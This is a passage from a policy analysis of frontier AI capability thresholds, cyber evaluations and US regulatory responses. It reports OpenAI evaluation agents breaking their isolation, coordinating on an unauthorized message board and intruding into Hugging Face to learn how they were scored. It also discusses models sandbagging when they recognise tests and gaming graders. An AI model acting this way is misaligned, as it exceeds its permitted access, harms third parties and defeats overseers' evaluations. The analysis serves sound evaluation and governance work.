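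Some wording doesn't separate what a model can do from what it refuses to do. Microsoft's lowest level for these weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about developing and delivering an attack. A highly capable model trained to refuse could therefore count as low-risk, along with a model that lacks the chemistry knowledge to answer. Microsoft also commits to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing, which should prevent this mistake in practice, but an auditor would have to read the two passages together to see that. For open-weight models, the difference between capability and behavior nearly disappears, because users can often train the refusals away.

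### How sure a developer must be

Even a precise threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the limit is three percentage points and the evidence is consistent with anything from one to four. The model is under the limit if it counts as over only once the developer has proved it, but the same model is over the limit if it counts as over until the developer can rule that out.

OpenAI used the cautious version with Astra. On August 7, after a few days of results, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold until September. If it had waited until then to act, the model would have gone more than three weeks without the added protection.

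The cautious wording, which treats a threshold as crossed unless the developer can rule it out, becomes more demanding as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for AI that can automate AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Once a company can rarely rule anything out, it treats every strong model as dangerous. That may be correct, but the threshold then no longer distinguishes one strong model from another. A framework should therefore state how sure the developer must be, and an auditor should treat the lack of such a statement as a gap.

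### Uniform thresholds or company thresholds

The main argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that they have often needed to change them. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later the company concluded that these capabilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards, and it changed the threshold so that reaching it would only trigger further testing. Between April and July 2026 it revised its threshold for automated AI research twice, and said the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". If Congress had put the 2023 thresholds into a statute, developers might still be spending effort on one that Anthropic no longer used to require stronger safeguards.

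The need for secrecy is another reason to leave some of the detail to companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that under its older policy, Anthropic kept a list of specific CBRN capabilities that would call for stronger protection, and shared it only with selected bodies such as the AI Safety Institute. A public list of the exact steps that worry biosecurity experts would help an attacker. It would also let a careless developer train its model to do badly on those steps only.

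On the other hand, a company that writes its own threshold can set it where its next model will pass, which puts more careful competitors at a disadvantage. Customers, officials and auditors also cannot compare two companies if "high" means something different at each. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons to rewrite a document that mostly dates from 2023, but when a company changes a threshold in the same weeks that its model reaches it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company learned something new or just wanted a more convenient threshold.

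The companies seem to accept much of this. In its policy, Anthropic concludes that the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has proposed thresholds that all leading laboratories would share, though *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves their exact level open.

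Different parties can set different parts of a threshold. A public body should decide, for all developers, how much harm counts as catastrophic, whether rival models belong in the baseline and how sure a developer must be. These are judgments about how much danger the public should accept, and companies have no special knowledge of them and a financial interest in the answers. Developers can propose the tests, such as the laboratory task that best represents the hard part of making a weapon, because that choice is technical and may change within months. They can keep the sensitive details in a confidential annex that auditors and officials can read, and revise the tests as models change. If a revision would turn a fail into a pass for a model already in development, the developer should have to report results under both the old and new tests.

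## Measuring whether a model enables serious cyberattacks

Testers can measure hacking ability more easily than most dangerous capabilities, because they can let a model attack a practice system and see within hours whether it got in. They have a much harder time judging how much damage the same model would do outside the test.

### Puzzles, real software and practice networks

The simplest test is an isolated security puzzle, known as a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate flaw, and the model passes if it produces the string. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 such puzzles, ranks them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench in May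 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent the following year.

Unlike a real target, a puzzle is designed to be solvable, so a flaw is certain to exist and the model can stop when it finds the flag. Solutions to many puzzles are also online, so a model's training data may include the answer. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers give their models different tools and prompts for these tests, which makes scores hard to compare between companies.

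Testers can also have a model look for flaws in real software. BountyBench contains 40 flaws for which companies had offered rewards to outside researchers, and the model must detect, exploit or repair them. The best score that Murray and colleagues recorded in 2025 was 12.5 percent. These flaws are already known. Searching for unknown flaws is closer to what an attacker would do, but no complete list of them exists, so the tester cannot tell how many the model missed. After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a reliable exploit, reach a system that runs the flawed version and get something of value from it.

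A cyber range tests the whole sequence on a simulated network of many computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a range called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Unlike a short puzzle, it requires planning and persistence. But the Forum points out that ranges may have no defenders, so nobody investigates an alarm or disconnects a machine. Ranges also can't measure how much harm a break-in would cause, since one hospital might restore its files from backups in a day while another might have to cancel operations for a month.

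In a controlled trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Trials are a more direct measure of how much a model helps people than the other tests are, but they reveal little about a model that can carry out an attack by itself.

### How effort changes the score

A model that fails a task once may succeed on a later try. If it solves the task in 2 percent of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 100 attempts is

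1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent.

An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would have an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that the model could not do the task.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same 2 percent chance of success. An average of 2 percent across 50 tasks could instead mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 49, in which case extra attempts would not help. Attackers also cannot always retry freely. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can fail 99 times without anyone noticing. But if each failed attempt on a live network carries a 5 percent chance that defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good, the chance of getting in is only about 29 percent, even with unlimited attempts.

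Evaluators can also let each attempt run longer. In 2026 AISI gave frontier models much larger token budgets for each task and tracked how their scores rose. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

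AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

Suppose that Elm, the invented developer from earlier sections, promises stronger safeguards once a model's time horizon reaches eight hours. One of these models would test well below that threshold with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. Elm could therefore choose the result by choosing the budget, without technically breaking its promise.

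The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the earlier estimate holds for those models, horizons are doubling about every three months with the larger budget.

The number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI estimates that a task requires thousands of tokens if it would take a person a minute, millions if it would take an hour, and billions if it would take a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are probably the ones that matter most for a serious attack.

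Large token budgets cost evaluators more than they cost attackers. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs $250, which a criminal gang could easily afford for one valuable target. An evaluator who ran ten attempts at each of 78 tasks, with that budget for each attempt, would pay $195,000 per model. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Until those methods are reliable, an evaluator should at least publish the budget and state whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. If the score was still rising, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

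More computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, as it can when it runs code or tries an attack. It also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the set. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model has all the abilities of the old one, and has to run the full set of tasks again.

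### When a model recognizes the test

A larger budget helps only if the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognizes a test might deliberately underperform, and its score would understate its ability. Practice systems are often easy to recognize because the company on the network has no customers and the instructions may mention a flag. The Forum lists models that conceal their abilities among the problems that better test methods must address.

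Testers can check whether a model is deliberately underperforming by comparing its scores on the same task in an artificial and a realistic setting. They can also train it further on similar tasks. A jump in its score after very little training would suggest that it already had the ability. Neither check is conclusive. For example, a model may do worse in the realistic setting because that version is harder.

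A test score can also overstate the ability it is meant to measure, because a model can raise its score by finding the answers or the grading program instead of solving the task. Getting into a protected grading system takes hacking skill too, however. An evaluator needs the full record of what the model did, as well as the score, to tell whether it solved the task, found the answers, or broke into the grading system.

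### The Frontier Model Forum's threat models

To connect test results with harm, developers write threat models, which describe who might attack what, by what steps and with what result. The Forum's February 2026 report sets out an approach based on discussions among its member companies:

- The developer picks severe outcomes, such as sabotage of critical infrastructure or a repeat of NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread through companies worldwide in 2017.
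- It divides each attack into steps and states what skills, tools and money the attacker has.
- It identifies the bottlenecks, which are the steps that stop most attackers.
- It chooses tests that show whether the model removes those bottlenecks.
- It revises all of this as attackers and defenses change.

The Forum names five abilities that may indicate a model has crossed a threshold: planning an attack, finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. For each ability, the developer assesses whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. No single test is enough to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the Forum acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would be enough.

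Using several kinds of evidence is sensible, but it makes it easier for a developer to explain away any one bad result. To make this harder, the developer could write down before testing which combinations of results would count as crossing the threshold. An auditor could then check the developer's decision against that rule.

The Forum also finds that companies mostly plan for attackers with little skill. Their frameworks generally do not discuss how the most skilled and best-funded groups, such as those working for governments, would use a model. These groups may gain less from a model, but they could do the most harm.

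### Putting probabilities on an attack

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate how much risk a higher test score adds, which a threat model written in words does not show. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, connected by arrows. Each node has a few possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first changes the probabilities of the second. The inputs include test results, records of past attacks, reports on what criminals are doing now and expert opinion. When new evidence arrives, a program recalculates every probability that depends on it.

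The paper sketches a network for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get passwords or other access, but gives no probabilities for it. A simplified path with partly invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose a share *q* of an attacker's emails are of expert quality and the rest are ordinary. The company's filter lets through 40 percent of the expert emails and 20 percent of the ordinary ones. Employees click on 54 percent of the expert emails that reach them and 12 percent of the ordinary ones. Those two click rates come from an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, in which fully automated AI messages did about as well as those of human experts. The chance that an email gets a click is

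*q* × 0.40 × 0.54 + (1 − *q*) × 0.20 × 0.12.

If a quarter of the emails are of expert quality, the chance is 7.2 percent. A new model that raises the share to three quarters would increase the chance to 16.8 percent. If the company then improved its filter to let through only 10 percent of the expert emails, the chance would fall to about 4.7 percent, lower than before the new model appeared. A capability threshold would reflect only the improvement in the model, not the improvement in the filter.

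One can also use the network to infer causes from effects. In the first case, expert emails account for 5.4 of the 7.2 percentage points, so there is a 75 percent chance that an email that got a click was of expert quality. Investigators could reason the same way to work out which change best explains a rise in successful attacks.

Murray and colleagues had already built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack and filled them with estimates. Their most detailed example covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that steal and lock the files of small and medium-sized companies, then demand payment. An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds.

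| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running the attackers' software | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering valuable data | 90% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% |
| Copying the data out | 85% |
| Locking the files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

The bottom figure is the product of the other nine, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. When either of two independent methods can complete a step, the network adds their probabilities and subtracts the probability that both work. If the methods work 50 and 40 percent of the time, the step succeeds 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 percent of the time.

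The paper estimates that 10 gangs of this kind each make 200 attempts a year, and that a successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. The expected damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The table shows why a high score on one kind of test may mean little. A model that made the second step certain would double the gangs' success rate, but one that made data gathering certain would raise it by only a ninth. The number of attempts could matter more. The estimate of 200 attempts rests largely on staff time, since an average attempt takes one person about five working days. If AI agents did enough of that work to allow 1,000 attempts a year, the damage would rise to about $512 million even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

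The estimates vary greatly in quality. To arrive at 10 gangs, the researchers assumed a total of 700 ransomware groups, then used four more assumptions to narrow these to the groups that fit the scenario. The paper gives a plausible range of 1 to 40. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each number would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. This process was too slow to repeat for every scenario, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower.

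The simulated experts' estimates for this one scenario run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year with the best AI of October 2025. A regulator that set a limit of $200 million could not tell from these estimates whether the model exceeded it. Some of the links from test scores to risk are also weak. For example, the paper had no test of ransom negotiation, so it used a benchmark of security puzzles instead. The paper calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

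For now, the method is more useful for finding disagreements than for setting legal limits. If a developer and an assessor both fill in the same network, they may discover that they agree about the model and disagree only about how many gangs exist. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that even a precise estimate would not settle how much risk is intolerable, which society has to decide.

### Attack and defense

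Since defenders and attackers both search for flaws, much depends on who finds one first and how quickly users install the repair.

Suppose a program has 1,000 unknown flaws. Defenders search it with a model that finds a share *a* of them, and they fix everything they find. Attackers then search the repaired program with an equally good model. If the two searches are independent, the attackers find

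1,000 × (1 − *a*) × *a*

flaws. That is 90 when *a* is 10 percent, 250 when it is 50 percent, and 90 again when it is 90 percent. Better models therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders always search first and fix everything. If attackers get the 90 percent model first, they find 900 flaws. An attacker may also need only one flaw, so even 90 could be far too many.

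Attackers can also exploit flaws after a patch is released. Murray and colleagues cite British government findings that criminals can often develop a working attack within a week of a patch's release, because the patch reveals where the flaw was. As many as 10 percent of devices may still lack the patch four months later. Many company thresholds focus on finding new flaws, but a model that helps attackers analyze patches faster could cause serious harm without finding any.

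Defenses can change from week to week, so the tests can become outdated too. A network that counted as well defended in January may be an easy target by June, or a much harder one if its owner has started using AI to watch for intruders. In the phishing experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, a model from 2024 detected 97 percent of the malicious emails with no false alarms.

Feedback is also fast. A model can try an attack on a copy of a program, see the error and try again within seconds, whereas it may take weeks to learn that a biology experiment has failed. This is probably one reason larger computing budgets raise cyber scores so much.

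### The Firefox flaws

Mozilla has fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that Claude Mythos Preview found. Anthropic had released the model only to selected users.

It is unclear whether such a result crosses the thresholds that the Forum had collected in January. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The fixes prove that the model found flaws, but they do not show how many it could turn into working attacks. One of Meta's thresholds covers automated attacks on critical flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Mozilla learned of these flaws in time to fix them, so on a literal reading the model did not cross that threshold. It might have crossed it if someone had stolen the model and used it first.

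Anthropic's January wording came closest, because it covered models that could significantly enhance sophisticated attacks and gave new chains of unknown flaws as an example. But the company's July policy has no cyber threshold, so an auditor relying on it would have had nothing to check Mythos against.

The 271 fixes also came too late to serve as a warning, because the model was already working on real software when it found the flaws. An earlier warning would have to come from tests run during training, with budgets large enough to show what the model could do.

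The number alone does not show how severe the flaws were, how much expert help the model had, or how many other tools would have found the same flaws. It also does not show what would happen with other software. Mozilla has skilled engineers who can fix a browser quickly and send users the update. The same model might find just as many flaws in an old hospital system that nobody maintains, and attackers would have the advantage there.

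### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

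Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the intrusion was strong evidence of capability close to OpenAI's Critical threshold for attacks planned from only a general goal. But OpenAI did not announce until August 7 that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. The threshold did not lead to enough protection in time, whatever the earlier tests had shown.

Part of the problem is that developers usually add protection only after they have tested a model and compared the results with a threshold. In this case, the harm happened during the test. A developer therefore has to secure the test environment before it has any results, against the most capable model it could plausibly have built.

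The number of agents matters too. If each of 700 agents had only a 0.5 percent chance of finding a way in by itself, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 97 percent. Agents that share what they learn could do even better. If a developer runs hundreds of agents together, testing them one at a time does not measure what the whole system can do.

The thresholds in the Forum's list describe what a model can do or what damage could result, but not whether it will attack someone without instructions. A developer could safely use a highly capable model that reliably stayed within its limits, while a weaker model that ignored its limits could cause trouble sooner. An assessor should therefore examine both capability and behavior.

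The incident does not show that the agents were trying to cause damage, or that they could have caused a catastrophe on the scale described in the FRONTIER Act. It is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because these agents were already in a hacking exercise, unlike most customers' agents.

### The cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect even software with no programming mistakes. The companies reported them to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

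OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms and will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes their statement as a strong sign that cryptography will not suddenly collapse.

A weakness can be a major discovery without being usable. Suppose that breaking a code used to take 2^128 operations and a new method reduces this to 2^100, a factor of 268 million. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would still need about 40,000 years. If a second discovery reduced the work to 2^80 operations, the same machine would need two weeks. A threshold that requires a working attack would be crossed only after the second discovery, when little time remained to replace the code.

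Most cyber tests would also miss this kind of ability. Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but each puzzle has a weakness that its author planted, so solving them all does not show that a model can find one that professional cryptographers have missed for years. Anthropic and OpenAI noticed it because they tested their models' cryptographic abilities separately. That testing worked, at least in that the companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models.

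Outsiders cannot tell whether a threshold played any part in this. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Without them, outsiders cannot check whether either company tightened its security before the discoveries, after them or not at all. A government assessor could examine the dates in confidence, which is a good reason to give one that right.

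The same article notes an apparent conflict between two US government notices of December 2. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true, because a spy agency could record encrypted messages today and read them years later when the attack improves. That risk matters a great deal for military secrets but very little for everyday data such as a grocery order.

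The companies credit researchers who were testing the models, so the announcement does not show that the models worked alone. It also does not show that criminals could repeat the work with models already on sale, and it omits the cost of the work. But two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, which is some reason to expect others to follow.

Developers could improve their thresholds by considering how long a repair takes. Mozilla can send out a new version of Firefox within days. Replacing a cryptographic method takes longer because it means changing a vast number of programs and devices. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to do this for their own systems, but then moved the deadline to the first half of 2027. For weaknesses that take years to repair, developers should strengthen safeguards when a model shows real progress toward an attack,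 because defenders won't have enough time to respond once it can carry one out.

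## What happens when a model reaches a threshold

When tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer usually decides what to do. No US law in force sets a level of dangerous ability at which a company must hold a model back. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are stronger safeguards, a delay, a government order to correct a specific fault, and suspension.

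### From test result to decision

Suppose Elm, the invented developer from earlier sections, has been using a new model internally for a month. A trial then shows that the model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work more than Elm's framework allows. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, Elm's managers would apply the framework and decide whether to release the model and whether staff could keep using it.

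Developers would not have to tell the government right away when a model reaches a threshold. The bill's fastest deadlines apply to a "critical safety incident", and a worrying test score does not count as one. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines such an incident as one of four events: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the developer loses control of a model, a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

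| Event | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Developer tells the Under Secretary | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe the incident occurred |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer tells law enforcement | 24 hours after discovery |
| IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | IVO tells the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after its conclusion |
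| Risks from internal use | Large developer sends the Under Secretary a summary | Every three months, unless they agree on another schedule |
| Release of a new model | Developer publishes its risk assessments and their results | On or before release |

If Elm got its result the day after sending a quarterly summary and did not release the model, officials might not learn of the result for three months unless Elm's IVO told them sooner. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to report a crossed threshold within days, even if nothing has gone wrong.

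The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the 15 days in California's law. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the June draft of the federal bill also allowed 15 days, as did the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published that month. After three days, a developer may know only that its agents reached a system they should not have. The July text sensibly lets the developer amend its report later.

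The IVO's 72-hour deadline for referral starts only when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so an assessor could spend a month deciding whether a risk is imminent and still meet it. The referral duty also covers only the largest developers' models, since smaller developers have no IVO and the compliance auditor has no duty to refer. However, the Secretary can act without a referral, and against any frontier developer.

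### Stronger safeguards and delay

Elm could start by adding filters for the dangerous laboratory work, checking users' identities or tightening the security around the weights. If it could do this quickly and prove that the new safeguards worked, it might not have to postpone the release. Otherwise it would have to postpone it.

During a delay, the developer can still give the model to selected users. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to approved security partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. R&D World (2026) reports that about 50 partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Such trusted access gives defenders a head start. It would probably help less against biological weapons, because defenders cannot fix weaknesses in the human body as they fix flaws in software.

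Delays matter more now that releases have sped up. R&D World cites a tracker that puts the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review would take up about three-fifths of the current gap, and a 90-day review would last longer than the gap itself. The review would delay the release by less if officials tested the model while the developer was still finishing it.

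### The federal review before release

Reports conflict on whether developers must let the federal government review their models. CloudEagle's *US Commerce Department Now Requires National Security Review* (2026), a news item from a software vendor, describes the review as mandatory for major releases such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. It cites no rule or order to support this.

The review is voluntary under the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework". Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Commerce Department's testing also depends on agreements with companies. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with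 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release. They build on earlier voluntary agreements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), and the testing takes place in classified settings.

Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The agencies had until August 1 to set this up. Earlier drafts would have allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

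The review covers only cyber ability, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping people make pathogens. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for developers to game, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place.

Although the review is voluntary, the government has forced a model off the market by other means. On June 12 it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. According to LawAI, a legal research group, this in practice required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public entirely. Mills reports that the Commerce Department acted after researchers found that users could bypass some safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

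TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) argues that even a nominally voluntary review could influence how companies build and release models. The Fable episode makes that more likely, because a company that declines a review now knows that the same government can stop its sales. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are a poor tool for deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough for anyone to use it.

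### Correction orders

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, an IVO can recommend a correction, but the developer has no clear duty to make it. The only direct power to stop a model applies in an emergency. A November 2026 proposal for correction orders would give the government an option between a recommendation and an emergency stop.

An official could order Elm to close, within 14 days, the route that a skilled attacker found in the sixth hour of testing. Most customers could keep using the model in the meantime. If the order later proved unnecessary, Elm would have lost some engineering time but little revenue.

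The order would work best if it specified a result, such as filters that withstand 200 hours of skilled attack, and let Elm decide how to achieve it. An official who prescribed a particular filter might choose one that fails, or one that blocks thousands of legitimate questions about vaccines. Elm would also need a quick way to appeal, and the government would need to retest the model before declaring the problem fixed.

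### Suspension in an emergency

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop training, release or internal use. It could also be narrower, for example by cutting off certain users or allowing use only with specified safeguards. If Elm received one, the timetable would be:

- On day 0 a provisional order takes effect. Elm would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger leaves no time.
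- By day 10 Elm can request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- By day 45 the provisional order lapses, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
- A final order, which the Secretary must issue before the provisional one lapses, lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new written finding each time.

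One provisional order and one final order could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days, nearly three times the current gap between releases. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so that a developer could not evade the order through distillation.

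How often the Secretary could use the emergency power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model presents an imminent risk as soon as that chance exists, even if no attack is under way. A court might well read the power more narrowly because Congress labeled it an emergency power. The Secretary could then do little about a model with poor safeguards until someone was about to misuse it. Congress should settle the question in the bill's definition.

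The Secretary, a political appointee, could also abuse this power, and does not need the Under Secretary's agreement to use it. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A Secretary could therefore suspend a company's model on weak evidence, let the order lapse after 45 days and never have to defend it in court. Congress would hear of the order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish it. Allowing courts to review any order that lasts more than two weeks would remove much of the danger without preventing a fast response.

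On the other hand, federal officials, including the president, could use only this section to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, so it is unclear whether the section would have prevented the Fable restrictions.

None of these powers exists yet. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by September 17, the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer.

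### When a delay pays

Suppose that a release could cause $1 billion of harm, and that a 40-day delay to fix the problem would cost $80 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. If *p* is the chance of the harm and the fix would prevent it, the delay pays when

*p* × $1 billion > $80 million,

or when *p* is above 8 percent. If the fix would remove only half the risk, the delay pays only above 16 percent.

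An unnecessary delay costs $80 million, and releasing a model that goes on to cause the harm costs $1 billion, or 12.5 times as much, so many false alarms can be worth accepting. If a regulator delayed 100 releases that each had an 8 percent chance of causing the harm, the delays would cost $8 billion and prevent about eight disasters, which would also have cost $8 billion. The policy would break even although about 92 of the delays were unnecessary, so even a regulator with good judgment would look too cautious most of the time.

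The harder problem is that nobody knows *p*. Suppose one assessor puts it at 5 percent and another at 12 percent. The expected loss from release would be $50 million on the lower estimate and $120 million on the higher one, so the assessors would make opposite decisions. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the average is 8.5 percent and delay is slightly better. If the lower one has a 60 percent chance of being right, the weighted average is 7.8 percent and release is better.

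Better evidence is worth paying for when the decision is this close. If the two estimates are equally likely, delay is the best choice and costs $80 million. If a further test could show which estimate is right, the developer would release the model in half of cases, at an expected loss of $50 million, and delay it in the other half, at a cost of $80 million. The average loss would be $65 million, which is $15 million less than delaying without the test, so the test would be worth running if it and the wait for its result cost less than $15 million in total.

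Developers and officials also have different incentives. If Elm had to pay for only a tenth of the harm through lawsuits but bore the full cost of a delay, delaying would save it money only if *p* were above 80 percent. An official has an incentive to delay, because the public will blame the official for a disaster but probably won't notice the benefits that a delay postponed. This is a reason to have someone other than the developer make the decision, and to require that person to publish the estimated costs of delaying and of not delaying.

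### Stopping just below the threshold

Suppose that a law requires a delay whenever the estimated chance of harm reaches 8 percent. A model at 7.9 percent has an expected loss of $79 million, and one at 8.1 percent has an expected loss of $81 million. The difference is only $2 million, but crossing the threshold costs the developer up to $80 million, so the developer would be willing to spend a great deal to reduce the estimate slightly.

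If a developer keeps its model below the threshold by making it safer, the law has worked. But the developer could also choose a weaker test, train the model to fail the test's specific tasks, or release the model just below the threshold and add more powerful tools a week later. Even honest developers could together create a large risk by stopping just below the threshold. If ten models each had a 7.9 percent chance of causing a disaster, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one disaster would be about 56 percent.

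A gradual scale would reduce this incentive. For instance, a developer might have to strengthen its filters at 3 percent, limit the model to trusted users at 5 percent and delay its release at 8 percent, so that avoiding any single step would not be worth $80 million. Developers could also be required to report results that fall just below a threshold, and how much effort they put into the test, so that officials could retest those models first.

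### Disclosure only

California's law mostly relies on disclosure, so the government does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law, so disclosure requirements can at least pass.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that disclosure was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when it was not yet clear what form the risks would take. Amodei now considers it insufficient because Mythos proved that the cyber risks are real. If disclosure were the only requirement, a company could publish an alarming result and release the model the same day.

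Supporters can reply that disclosure encourages honest testing, because developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly if a bad result could block a release. This is a real drawback of the power to block releases, but developers that sell models already have a commercial reason to avoid bad results. Independent testing would address the problem under either system.

### Approval before release

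Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse releases that fail safety tests. In August, the think tank Third Way also proposed approval before release.

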